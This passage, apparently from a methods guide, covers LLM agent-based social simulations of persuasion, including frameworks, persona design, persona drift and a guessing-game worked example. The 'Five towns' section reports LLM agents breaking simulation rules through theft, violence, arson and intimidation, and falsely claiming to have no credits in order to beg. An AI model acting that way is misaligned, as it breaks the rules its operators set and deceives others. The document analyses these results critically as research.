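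The usual design is to change one feature of the society and compare it with an unchanged copy. *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews a misinformation study of this kind, in which encouraging comments did not significantly reduce the spread. Labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking certain influential accounts did, particularly in networks where a few accounts hold most of the links. It is hard to trace a change of opinion to its cause in a simulated city, though, because so much happens at once. The shop owner might change their mind because of a leaflet, a neighbour or a better week's takings, and separating these causes requires further runs with one of them removed. The successor, AgentSociety 2, should make this easier because it has interchangeable environment modules and can replay an experiment.

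Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, focus on what would have happened otherwise. They reduce a simulation to two equations:

$$B_t = f(P, E_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = g(E_t, B_t)$$

At each step, the function $f$ takes the population $P$ and the environment $E_t$ and produces the behaviour $B_t$. It can be a language model, a written rule or a mixture. The function $g$ then updates the environment for the next step. At any step, the researcher can copy the run and change the environment in one of the copies. For example, the city could announce an exemption for furniture collections in only one copy. The framework offers five collections of personas and 21 sources of real-world data, with controls that keep later information out of earlier steps.

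One of its seven case studies estimates an index of consumer confidence from simulated households, for a period after the backbone model's training data ends. This is a good design because the model can't have memorised the answer. Comparing branches is difficult because even two unchanged copies will usually diverge as the backbone model samples different words. The researcher therefore needs several copies with the exemption and several without, and should check that the difference between the groups is larger than the differences within them.

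### Swapping one part of an agent

When two studies disagree, their agents usually differ in several ways at once. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the company Sakana AI, lets researchers change one part of an agent while keeping the rest the same. It divides an agent into a language model, a configuration (which includes the persona), a memory and a set of tools. The team also rebuilt ten tasks from earlier research, including OASIS and SOTOPIA, so that an agent designed for one task can be used in another. A researcher could replace only the memory to test whether the shop owner gives in because the program forgets earlier objections.

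In one experiment, agents carried their memories from one environment into another, and their earlier experiences affected how they behaved there. Another experiment simulated how a market would react to new US tariffs, and the simulated market moved in the same direction as the real one. This is weak evidence, because a market can only go up or down and a random guess would be right half the time. If a rebuilt version of an old study gives the same numbers, the original code did what its designers reported, but any flaw in the original design remains.

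### Settings that can decide the outcome

In any framework, a few settings can produce a finding regardless of what the agents argue, including the choice of which agents see each other's posts. Suppose 30 of 100 residents support the charge. If everyone reads everyone, each resident sees a minority in favour, but if the supporters have the most followers, many residents will see mostly support. The million-agent run in OASIS had a network of this shape, with 196 core accounts at its centre. Shuffling the opinions among the agents while keeping the links fixed would show whether the result depends on which opinions the central agents hold.

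The feed can have a similar effect. When it ranks posts by likes, a post that gets a few early likes reaches more agents and collects more likes, whether or not it is persuasive. A second run that shows posts newest first or in random order gives a useful comparison.

Memory determines whether persuasion can build up or wear off. An agent whose program keeps only the last few messages may accept an argument it rejected an hour earlier. Keeping every message doesn't solve the problem if the model uses them poorly. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) put the same characters through a series of scenes. Agents with a simple memory became worse at reaching their goals over time, while people did consistently well.

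The list of actions limits what can happen. If the shop owner cannot leave, the persuader can use every argument, and the simulation will probably overstate how often people give in. Listing an action can also suggest it, so a backbone model may choose "dislike" or "punch" more often when they are listed than when it has to produce them unprompted.

Turn order matters most in groups. Concordia lets agents act simultaneously, one after another, or independently at any time. Agents cannot copy each other within a round if they all act at once. When they take turns, an agent that always speaks first has an advantage unrelated to its arguments, but drawing a new random order each round removes that advantage.

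### A year on a network without people

Some studies use these worlds to learn about agents rather than people. Chirper.ai is a social network like X where every user is a language-model agent with a memory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed about 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents started with a backstory, but 4,805 had none.

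The agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as expected by chance. Their posts resembled their backstories less over time. The similarity between agents linked by a follow grew sixfold over a year, even among agents without a backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this growth consistent with social influence, but call their study descriptive rather than causal.

Other explanations are possible. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the platform ran its agents on a pool of different language models, and changes in that pool could have altered all the agents' writing. Hashemi and Macy also found that a detector recognised the posts as machine-written more and more easily, which suggests that style was changing across the whole platform. If so, linked agents would have become more alike even if they had ignored each other. Tracking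 unlinked pairs of agents over the same months would help to settle this.

Hashemi and Macy trained a program to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative, which gives some idea of how much the agent's neighbours matter. Given only the backstory in the agent's starting prompt, the program scored 64 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Adding the neighbours' posts and leanings raised the score to 69, so most of the usable information came from the starting prompt.

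Whether the agents' network looks more politically divided than human networks depends on the measure. Assortativity is 0 when links ignore political leaning and 1 when they only join people on the same side. It was 0.13 for the agents and 0.58 for people, so the agents mixed more across political lines. But on a separate measure of polarisation, the agents scored 0.78 and people scored 0.33 to 0.42, so the agents looked more divided. There were also far more liberal agents (1,678) than conservative ones (310).

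Hashemi and Macy then ran an experiment on 500 agents that had posted toxic messages. They asked half of the agents whether they would share the same message again, and asked the other half the same question with an instruction to consider the harm first. The agents given the instruction were 43 per cent less willing to share the message. This is better evidence of cause and effect because the two groups differed only in the instruction, but Hashemi and Macy recorded only what the agents said they would do and did not check what they posted afterwards.

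### Five towns with different models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each. Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, ran them for up to 15 days. Each town had more than 40 places, live weather and news, over 120 tools, and a town hall where proposals needed 70 per cent of the vote to pass. Agents needed energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but agents had tools for all three. Roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town, and only the backbone model differed. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

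| Backbone model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed false claims to have no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 or 237 | 7 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the project. It gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. The last column counts confirmed cases, not the agents involved. In each case, an agent begged for credits, the town's currency, by claiming to have none when the records showed it had some.

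The totals are misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's town had 683 crimes over 15 days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. Grok's had 183 in four days, which is the same rate, or a higher one after accounting for agents that died during the run. The same is true of begging. Claude's town had the most false claims, but its rate of 0.12 per agent per day was close to that of Grok's town, which was at least 0.1.

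The mixed town was meant to test whether agents pick up habits from their neighbours. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, which were peaceful in a town of their own, adopted intimidation and theft there. But the breakdown by agent shows that the two Claude agents committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, which is weak evidence of bad influence. The Grok agents changed more, with crimes falling from 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Agents with the same model also differed widely. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 crimes, while the third committed 3, so something other than the model, perhaps their roles or an early quarrel, must have mattered a great deal.

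Angelo (2026) presented the results as a ranking in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about rankings, and their design would not support any. They ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but their figures come from one representative run per town. A single run can show that an outcome is possible, such as a town of Grok agents dying out within four days, but not how often it happens.

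Nor do ten agents make up for having one town. They read each other's messages and retaliate against each other, so one early fire can shape everything that follows. The unit to count is the town. Suppose two models behave alike on average, and each gets $k$ towns. The chance that all of model A's towns have more crime than all of model B's is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{2k}{k}}$$

if ties do not occur. With one town each, this is 1 in 2, so a difference in the expected direction means almost nothing. With three towns each it is 1 in 20, and with four it is 1 in 70. A few complete reruns therefore add more than a longer run or a larger town. Akkil and colleagues' remark that the pattern was consistent is encouraging, and the figures from the other runs would let readers judge how consistent.

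### Matching the framework to the question

Many persuasion studies need none of these worlds, because a persuader, a persuadee and a belief probe fit in a short program that the researcher writes from scratch. The researcher knows every word that reaches the backbone model, so no feed, summary or game master can affect the result unnoticed. Other people can read the whole program in an afternoon. But the researcher has to write the code for saving data and handling failed calls, and a bug in it may go unnoticed because nobody else uses the program. A framework becomes worthwhile when the experiment depends on something laborious to build, such as a realistic feed or a city.

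| Research question | Suitable choice | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does an argument change an agent's stated opinion in a conversation? | Small purpose-built simulator | Errors in the researcher's own code |
| How do feeds and followers affect what spreads? | OASIS | Whether the ranking alone produces the result |
| Can an agent win over someone whose goal conflicts with its own? | SOTOPIA | Whether agreement reflects a change of opinion |
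| What happens in a group where agents can try anything? | Concordia | Whether the game master decides who is convinced |
| How do a policy's effects on daily life change opinions? | AgentSociety | Which of several causes was responsible |
| What would have happened without a particular event? | SocioVerse2 | How far unchanged copies drift apart |
| Does a finding depend on the agents' memory, persona, tools or model? | Shachi | Flaws carried over from the original study |
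| How do many agents behave in a setting of the researcher's own design? | AgentScope | Which version has the necessary features |

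## Giving agents roles, personalities and behaviour

A framework supplies the setting, but the researcher still has to write the text that makes one agent different from another. That text usually mixes four ingredients. A role is the part an agent plays in the experiment, such as persuader, persuadee or moderator. A background consists of facts about a life, such as age, education and job. Personality is a general disposition, such as being anxious or outgoing. Behaviour instructions state how the agent should act in the conversation. A persona for the furniture shop owner could include all four:

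| Ingredient | Text in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Role | You are a resident talking to a stranger about the city's plan to charge cars for entering the centre. |
| Background | You are 52, left school at 18 and own a furniture shop in the centre. You oppose the charge because customers collect their tables by car. |
| Personality | You are sociable, a little anxious and slow to trust people you don't know. |
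| Behaviour | Reply in one to three sentences. If an argument doesn't convince you, explain why. You may end the conversation at any time. |

Many prompts combine an agent's role, personality and behaviour in one sentence. "You are a stubborn old shopkeeper who never backs down" contains an age, a job, a trait and an instruction. If the agent then rejects every argument, the researcher can't tell which of these caused it, and the instruction to never back down largely determines the result in advance. Putting each on a separate line makes it easier to change one while keeping the others fixed.

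### From a population to a prompt in AgentScope

Writing 200 personas by hand takes days, but the 2024 extension of AgentScope automates the process. The researcher starts with a configuration file that gives the population size and, for each attribute, a list of categories and their proportions. The example from Pan and colleagues has 1,000 people, half male and half female, with a fifth at each of five education levels from elementary school to a Ph.D. AgentScope has templates for age, gender, occupation, nationality and education, and researchers can add other attributes.

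When the simulation starts, the program draws values for each agent's attributes and saves them as JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. One resident's record might be `{"Age": "45-64", "Education Level": "High School", "Occupation": "Shop owner"}`. The program inserts this record into a meta prompt, a prompt for producing part of another prompt, and uses it to have a language model write a description of a person with a name, age, gender, job and a paragraph about personality. The program also changes the temperature and random seed to get more variety.

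GPT-4o described an agent with a bachelor's degree as Thomas Reed, a 29-year-old software engineer who is meticulous, curious and always ready to help his colleagues. The program pastes each description into the agent's system prompt, along with the rules of the experiment and an instruction to follow the character background strictly.

This saves a lot of work, but the language model then fills in details that the researcher should decide. If the file specifies only a degree, the model fills in the job and the personality, and it may make graduates more analytical than other people. A difference between education groups would then partly be a difference in personality. This could account for some of the effect that education had on agents' guesses when Pan and colleagues tested the pipeline on groups of 200. The researcher can avoid this by making personality an attribute in the file and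 drawing it separately from education.

Reading some of the descriptions also helps. The two that Pan and colleagues published both praise men called Thomas heavily. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but counting the names and adjectives in 200 descriptions takes minutes.

### Drawing attributes together

Suppose the researcher wants 200 residents for the study of the city's charge. In this invented city, 35 per cent of adults are aged 25 to 44, and 20 per cent of adults are retired. If the program draws age and occupation independently, the expected number of retired people aged 25 to 44 is

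$$200 \times 0.35 \times 0.20 = 14$$

In each cell of the table, the first number comes from independent draws and the second from a realistic population.

| Age | Student | Working | Retired | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 2 / 14 | 12 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 20 |
| 25–44 | 7 / 5 | 42 / 59 | 14 / 0 | 7 / 6 | 70 |
| 45–64 | 7 / 1 | 42 / 53 | 14 / 6 | 7 / 10 | 70 |
| 65 and over | 4 / 0 | 24 / 3 | 8 / 34 | 4 / 3 | 40 |
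| Total | 20 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 200 |

The totals are identical, so a researcher who checks only those will not notice anything wrong. But independent draws produce 18 retired people under 45 and four students over 65, while only 8 of the 40 oldest residents are retired. The language model will probably invent a story to explain each record, such as a 23-year-old who retired after selling a company. If retired residents in the real city oppose the charge because they find buses tiring, nearly half of the agents representing them will be too young to have that reason.

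The solution is to draw from the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination. One way is to draw the age first and then the occupation from the proportions for that age:

$$P(\text{age}, \text{occupation}) = P(\text{age}) \times P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{age})$$

AgentScope's example file lists each attribute separately and has no entry for combinations. A researcher can represent combinations by defining a single attribute with categories such as "65 or over and retired", given a proportion of 0.17 in this example. This soon becomes unwieldy, since four age groups, four occupations, five education levels and two genders already make 160 combinations. It is easier to draw whole records from a census sample or a survey, where each row describes a real person. NVIDIA's *Person Sampling in Data Designer* also offers a ready-made collection of personas that it describes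 as demographically accurate, and a quick generator of random personal details for when realistic proportions don't matter.

### Detailed personas, real people and bare opinions

TinyTroupe, a Python library from Microsoft, is built around very detailed personas. Most tools give the language model only a short description, and it fills in the rest in ways that nobody can inspect. *TinyTroupe* (Salem, Sim and colleagues, 2025) recommends making a persona as long and detailed as possible and writing it as a structured record or in code. The sample on Microsoft's *TinyTroupe* page begins with Lisa Carter, a 28-year-old data scientist who is curious, analytical, friendly and persistent. The library can also generate a persona from a brief request, such as a Brazilian doctor who loves pets and nature. The language model then invents most of the details, but the researcher can correct them before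 the simulation starts.

TinyTroupe has also influenced how other projects write behaviour instructions. Developers train most language models to be more accurate and polite than many people are. *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025), which simulates travel in Toulouse, adapts TinyTroupe's approach to this problem. Its prompt tells the agent that it is a real person and must pretend not to know anything its persona wouldn't know. It also tells the agent to make mistakes, forget things and be nasty.

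Instructions to pretend have limits, however. When Pan and colleagues had an agent play a seven-year-old in their guessing game, it calculated two-thirds of 66.67 as 44.44, noted that children of that age would not do the exact arithmetic, and chose 40. The agent described a child's limitations but didn't reason like a child. An agent told to play a persuadee who is poorly informed about traffic policy may have the same problem.

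Salem and colleagues tested their tool on only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and noticed that agents often behaved differently from real people. They regard the simulations as exercises in imagination, and Microsoft advises against basing decisions directly on them.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024) describes a more expensive approach, in which researchers built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 real people. They tested the agents on the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), a personality questionnaire and five economic games. Because each agent represents a real person, they could compare its answers with that person's. This is a stricter test than comparing averages, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) are sceptical about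 replacing people with agents, but they accept that these agents closely mirrored their counterparts' attitudes and behaviour. They add that this took two hours of interview per person and that agents with less background information drift away from their personas.

Survey answers are cheaper to collect than interviews. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from LLM-Digital-Twin, provides each participant's complete survey with their answers, a written summary and a structured JSON version. Personas built from survey answers combine attributes realistically because each one comes from a single person. The researcher must leave out any answer that the simulation is supposed to predict. For example, if a persona includes the participant's answer about road charges, an agent that gives the same answer has only copied it.

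A stance-only persona states an opinion and little else. Mooney and colleagues used lines such as "You like taxes immensely", though they combined them with demographic details. A bare stance lets researchers set an agent's starting opinion precisely, which is useful for studying how views spread through a network. It is a poor basis for studying which arguments work, because the prompt gives the agent no reasons for its opinion. If a shop owner persona opposes a charge because it would affect furniture collections, a persuader can respond by proposing an exemption for them. An agent told only "You oppose the charge" has to invent an objection, so the persuader may really be arguing with the backbone model's idea of a typical opponent.

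### Whether agents act on their own answers

An agent also has to behave in line with its persona. Mooney and colleagues tested whether agents' survey answers predict their conduct in a later conversation, as they would for people. They chose nine topics, from Coca-Cola versus Pepsi to taxes and immigration. For each topic, they combined every region, age group, gender, type of area and education level on their list to get 960 backgrounds. They then made five versions of each background (no stance, a mild stance for or against, and a strong stance for or against), which gave 4,800 agents per topic.

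Each agent first rated a statement such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society" from 1 to 5. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others influence it, which gave it an openness score. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic for up to five turns each, and another language model rated how much they agreed, also from 1 to 5. The team used nine open models to test six predictions from research on people.

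| Prediction | Models that passed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Agents with similar opinions agree more | 5 |
| Agents that are more open agree more | 7 |
| A firm stance increases agreement between allies and reduces it between opponents | 1 |
| Two agents that share a dislike agree more than two whose ratings differ | 0 |
| When two agents hold the same opinion, the topic doesn't affect how much they agree | 0 |
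| Among opponents, the least open agree least | 1 |

The agents' behaviour looked broadly human. With Gemma 3 12B, the model the team examined most closely, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical opinions to 1.90 for pairs with completely opposed opinions. But telling both opponents to take a firm stance raised their agreement by 0.20, when it should have fallen. Pairs that shared a strong dislike scored about 2.6, compared with 4.8 for pairs that shared a strong liking. Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents are not behaviourally coherent, even when each answer looks human on its own.

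Some of these failures may be measurement errors. In one published conversation, two agents both oppose immigration, and each complains about its effect on the country. The judge scored them 2 once and then 1, which means complete disagreement, three times. In another, two agents that both prefer autumn to spring got a 2 every time. The judge seems to have rated whether the agents agreed with the opening question rather than with each other. Two agents that both preferred mountains to beaches scored 4 and 5, so it did not always do this. But the same judge rated all nine models, so this error could explain much of the result for shared dislikes. It could also affect the comparison of topics, where the differences were largest among pairs with a shared dislike.

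The openness score is questionable too. Mooney and colleagues describe adding up the "yes" answers to all nine questions, but two of these ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with people and whether it stands firm under opposition. A "yes" to either indicates resistance but raises the openness score.

The study also includes evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. One agent gave the highest rating to the statement that beaches are better than mountains, then told its partner that mountains were "more my thing". This shows that an agent can contradict its own survey answers, but the study's pass rates don't reliably measure how often this happens. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for stronger models.

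### Setting a personality and getting the behaviour

Researchers usually describe personality, in both people and agents, using the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad). A researcher can set a trait by putting adjectives in the persona, such as "trusting, generous and cooperative" for high agreeableness. The agent then fills in a standard questionnaire, so the researcher can see whether the trait's score changed.

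There is good evidence that Big Five prompts can make agents describe themselves, or write, in recognisably different ways, so they are useful when a study needs such agents. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an agreeable persona sharply raised models' self-reported agreeableness with all three methods of writing the prompt. One method came from Greg Serapio-García and colleagues' psychometric framework for measuring and shaping traits in language models. The paper also cites evidence that human readers can often recognise the personality an agent has been given. It also compares six models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. After training, their Big Five scores varied about 40 per cent less between repeated runs, and the scores were related to each other more as they are in people. For example, models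 that described themselves as conscientious also reported more self-control, and those that reported more neuroticism reported less.

Persuasion studies need more than that, because an agreeable persuadee should also give in more easily. Han and colleagues tested this with moral dilemmas that have no correct answer. Each of 12 models answered a dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched. They then used an agent's scores to predict whether it had been given the agreeable persona. In one analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of having that persona by about 52, while the same increase in switching multiplied them by only about 1.03. The largest multiplier for switching across the three kinds of prompt was about 1.4. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control changed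 the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

Personality is a weak guide to conduct in people as well. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. At 0.20, the trait explains about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variance in the behaviour. But this weak link doesn't fully account for a mismatch between an agent's persona and its conduct. If a persona raises agreeableness by two standard deviations and the correlation is 0.20, conduct should still shift by about 0.4 standard deviations.

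Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tried more specific questions on 11 models, such as whether an agent intended to turn over cards carefully in a given game rather than whether it was cautious in general. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was 0.40, or 16 per cent of the variance, for risk-taking, honesty and yielding to others' opinions. That is within the usual range for people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.07 on the same tasks, or less than 1 per cent of the variance.

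The correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour were weaker when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for yielding to others' opinions it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The earlier answers had apparently been influencing the agents' behaviour because they were still in the prompt. Adding one of 30 character descriptions made the questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but the correlation for yielding rose only to 0.09.

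In a persuasion experiment, if the shop owner's agent has just stated that it rarely changes its mind, that sentence becomes part of the prompt for its next reply and may itself make the agent resist. Researchers should therefore ask personality questions of a separate copy of the agent that takes no further part in the experiment.

The backbone model also shapes an agent's behaviour, even without a persona. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. They identified six stable tendencies, such as planning ahead and being talkative, that differed between models even after they adjusted for the task and the surrounding software. The models' answers to Big Five personality questions barely predicted these tendencies. Self-reported extraversion had a correlation of only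 0.07 with energetic language. So an agent given the persona of a shop owner may be more talkative with one model than with another.

A stronger model won't necessarily follow its persona better. *PersonaGym* (2024) tested ten models with 200 personas and 10,000 questions, and GPT-4.1 got the same score as the older and much weaker Llama 3 8B. Neither is a recent model, but the result is a good reason to test persona-following directly. Few researchers seem to compare models in this way. *Using AI for User Representation*, an analysis of 83 prompts for generating personas, reports that nearly all the resulting personas include demographic details but that comparisons of several models are rare.

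### Drift and flattening

Han and colleagues note that the effects of a persona often fade over long interactions, which researchers call persona drift. One likely reason is that the persona makes up less of the prompt as the conversation grows. A 100-word persona is the main thing the model reads at the start, but after 20 messages of 80 words each it is about 6 per cent of the text.

In a persuasion experiment, persona drift can be mistaken for persuasion. When the shop owner's support for the charge rises from 30 to 55, the persona may have faded and exposed the model prior, which is the opinion the backbone model gives with no persona, conversation or feed. If support also rises from 30 to 45 in a run of idle chat, the arguments account for only 10 of the 25 points.

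Repeating the persona before every reply may reduce drift, but it also reminds the agent that it opposes the charge, which could make it unrealistically hard to persuade. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the background and personality but leave out the starting opinion. Developers can also train models to stay in character. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach and argues that existing measures of consistency are too narrow for open-ended conversation.

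An agent can also be inconsistent within a single reply. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) gives the example of a persona that is neither introverted nor extroverted. One agent playing this persona might be moderate throughout its reply, while another swings between the two extremes. Both could get the same score if the researcher rates each reply as a whole, so it is better to rate smaller pieces of text.

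Simulating a group of people can flatten the differences between them. Mooney and colleagues cite research in which simulated populations matched people's average opinions but varied much less, and in which members of the same identity group came out too alike. Their own transcripts contain stereotypes, such as a woman in her sixties from the South who begins a reply with "Oh, honey" and a rural man of the same age who says "I reckon". The prompts gave age, gender, region, type of area and education, sometimes with a stance, so the folksy speech came from the model.

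A simulation can get every group's average right and still have far too little variation within each group. Suppose average support for the charge is 35 among older drivers and 50 among other residents, with a standard deviation of 25 in both groups. If opinions are normally distributed, a randomly chosen older driver is more supportive than a randomly chosen other resident about one time in three. If the agents have the same averages but a standard deviation of 8, this falls to about one time in eleven. The simulated city then looks far more divided than the real one. A persuader would also meet hardly any older drivers who were already half convinced, who may be the easiest to win over.

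### Checks before the experiment

A manipulation check tests whether an instruction had its intended effect. To check the starting opinion, the researcher can run the belief probe on a fresh copy of each agent, which also catches clerical errors. In the list of stances from Mooney and colleagues, the instruction labelled as agreeing that beaches are better than mountains is "You like mountains and despise beaches". The mistake did little harm because the team measured every agent's opinion afterwards, but a study that relied on the labels would have wrongly counted these agents as preferring beaches.

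Researchers need to test a personality trait by observing behaviour as well as by questionnaire. If some simulated shop owners are supposed to be easier to persuade than others, researchers can give them all the same weak argument and compare their replies. A program can also set susceptibility to persuasion as a number instead of including it in the persona, as with an agent that updates its belief by a formula.

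The persona-swap test shows whether the persona affects the outcome. Suppose a shop owner and a nurse discuss the charge, and the shop owner always speaks first and always changes sides. The researcher swaps the two personas and keeps everything else the same, including the model and the speaking order. If the shop owner still changes sides when speaking second, the persona probably matters. If the nurse now changes sides, the speaking order is the more likely cause. Both arrangements need many repetitions because the output varies from run to run. Swapping a single line, such as the occupation, shows which part of the persona is responsible.

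To check the spread within a group, the researcher can compare the agents' answers with those of real people from the same group. This requires some care, because random variation can pass for a difference of opinion. When Pan and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.05 to 1, the standard deviation of their agents' guesses grew from 6.5 to 8.2, although the agents had no personas. Running each persona several times separates the two sources of variation:

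$$\text{share due to personas} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between personas and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated runs of the same persona. If the variance between personas is 100 and the variance between repeated runs is 400, personas account for 20 per cent of the total variance. Most of the disagreement between agents would then be noise, and adding more personas of the same kind would not change that. Zhao and colleagues used the same measure to find out how much an agent's behaviour depends on its backbone model.

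A researcher can test whether an agent stays consistent over many turns by running a conversation that contains no persuasion. After the first, tenth and twentieth messages, the researcher copies the agent and asks the copy about its job, its personality and its opinion of the charge. Using a copy keeps these questions out of the original conversation, where they could remind the agent of its persona. If the copy made after the twentieth message no longer mentions the furniture shop, or now supports the charge, the experiment needs shorter conversations or a better way to keep the persona in the prompt.

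## A worked example: the guessing game in AgentScope

One experiment shows how much the choice of prompt, persona and backbone model can matter. In July 2024, Pan and colleagues had agents in AgentScope play a guessing game, which they also used for the timings reported earlier. Each agent names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Newer models have since replaced the six open models in the experiment, so the exact figures may not hold today. The game is still a good example because every answer is a single number, theory predicts what perfectly rational players would do, and economists have recorded what real people do. Persuasion studies have no such theory and often no human data.

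### What rational players and real people choose

The average cannot be higher than 100, so the winning number cannot be higher than 66.7, and nobody has a reason to go above that. If all the players realise this, the average cannot be higher than 66.7 either, and the highest sensible number falls to 44.4. Repeating the argument gives 29.6, then 19.8, and after $n$ steps the limit is

$$100 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

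which shrinks towards 0. If everybody names 0, no player can do better by changing only their own number. Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium. This game has no other, because whoever named the highest number above 0 could improve their chances by lowering it.

People rarely reason all the way to 0. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds in a classroom, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about 13 dollars) per round. In the four groups that played with a ratio of two-thirds (67 people), the average number in the first round was 36.73, and nobody chose 0.

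Their choices suggest that they started from 50, the middle of the range, rather than from 100. A player who expects an average of 50 should name 33.3. One who expects everyone else to name 33.3 should name 22.2, and another step gives 14.8. Almost half of the choices were close to 33.3 or 22.2, and at most a tenth were near 14.8 or lower. The winning number was about 24.5, so a perfectly logical player who named 0 would have lost. To win, a player has to guess how far the others will reason and go one step further.

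### The effect of a few words in the prompt

The most basic prompt gave agents the rules and told them to report only a number. With most models, the agents answered around 50. Mistral AI's 8x7B and 8x22B models gave lower averages, 36.63 and 31.69.

Pan and colleagues then replaced that last instruction with a request to think step by step before answering. With Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, the winning number, which is two-thirds of the average guess, fell from 33.70 to 12.76, so the average fell from about 50.6 to 19.1. This is probably because an agent that has to answer at once gives the obvious midpoint, but can work downwards from it if allowed to write out its reasoning first. In one published answer, a Qwen2-72B agent works through 50, 33.33, 22.22 and 14.81 and then chooses 14.

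Two further prompts kept the step-by-step request. One added a note that all players were rational, and the other added both that note and a second one saying that all players would try to guess each other's strategies. The agents played five rounds under each prompt, and before each new round the program gave them the previous round's winning number. Qwen2-72B's average in the fifth round was 25.16 with the basic prompt, 2.02 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.14 with the note about rationality and 0.15 with both notes.

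The notes make 0 a much less interesting result. The argument for 0 depends on every player being rational, and the prompt supplies that assumption, so the agents only had to finish the argument. Real players have good reason to doubt that everyone else is rational. A persuasion study would have the same problem if the shop owner's persona included always listening to good arguments.

### Personas, mixed models and temperature

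Pan and colleagues tested personas by giving groups of 200 agents generated backgrounds with different levels of education. Agents with more education generally named lower numbers. The largest gap between the average answers of any two levels was 3.49 for Mistral's 8x22B model, 5.72 for Llama3-70B and 8.24 for Qwen2-72B. In one transcript, an agent playing a ten-year-old called Emily calculates two-thirds of 50 as 32 and settles on 30, partly because it "sounds nice". An agent playing a research scientist with a doctorate continues the reasoning for several more steps and picks 15.

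Pan and colleagues consider this behaviour consistent with the agents' backgrounds, but they did not compare the agents with real people at each level of education. The behaviour also fits what a model might have learned about clever scientists and confused children. The effect of education is fairly small. For Qwen2-72B, the largest gap between education levels was about 8 points, while asking agents to think step by step lowered the average by 31.

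Whether an agent has a persona may matter more than which persona it has. With the step-by-step prompt and no persona, more than 30 per cent of the agents running on Mistral's 8x22B model answered around 0. With personas, agents on the same model averaged between 29 and 33 at every level of education. The instruction to follow the character strictly may have discouraged the textbook answer of 0, even for characters with a doctorate.

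As expected, agents playing economists or professors of game theory named lower numbers than those playing psychologists, athletes, artists or writers. One agent playing a professor reasoned that most players would stop after about two steps and chose 15, which is a better guess than 0 against human opponents.

In another experiment, agents using three different models played against each other. In the first round, those using Llama3-70B named numbers around 33, those using Mistral's 8x22B consistently named 0, and those using Qwen2-72B mostly named numbers between 0 and 50. The Qwen agents won that round because too few of the others had named 0. The Mistral agents won the next three rounds as the average fell, and the Qwen agents won the last.

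One transcript from this game shows why judging agents by their answers alone can be misleading. The last winning number was 15.90, and the agent correctly calculated that the winning number would stay the same if everyone repeated their choices. It then chose 15.89, citing a nonexistent rule against repeating the winning number.

The three models also played as teams, with each team reporting its members' average. In the round shown in the published transcripts, the team using Mistral's 8x22B averaged 39.36, although agents using that model had consistently chosen 0 when playing alone. The equilibrium is 0 in both versions, so the different wording of the rules probably explains much of the change. A researcher who ran only one version would have concluded either that the model was perfectly rational or that it reasoned no further than an average person, depending on the version.

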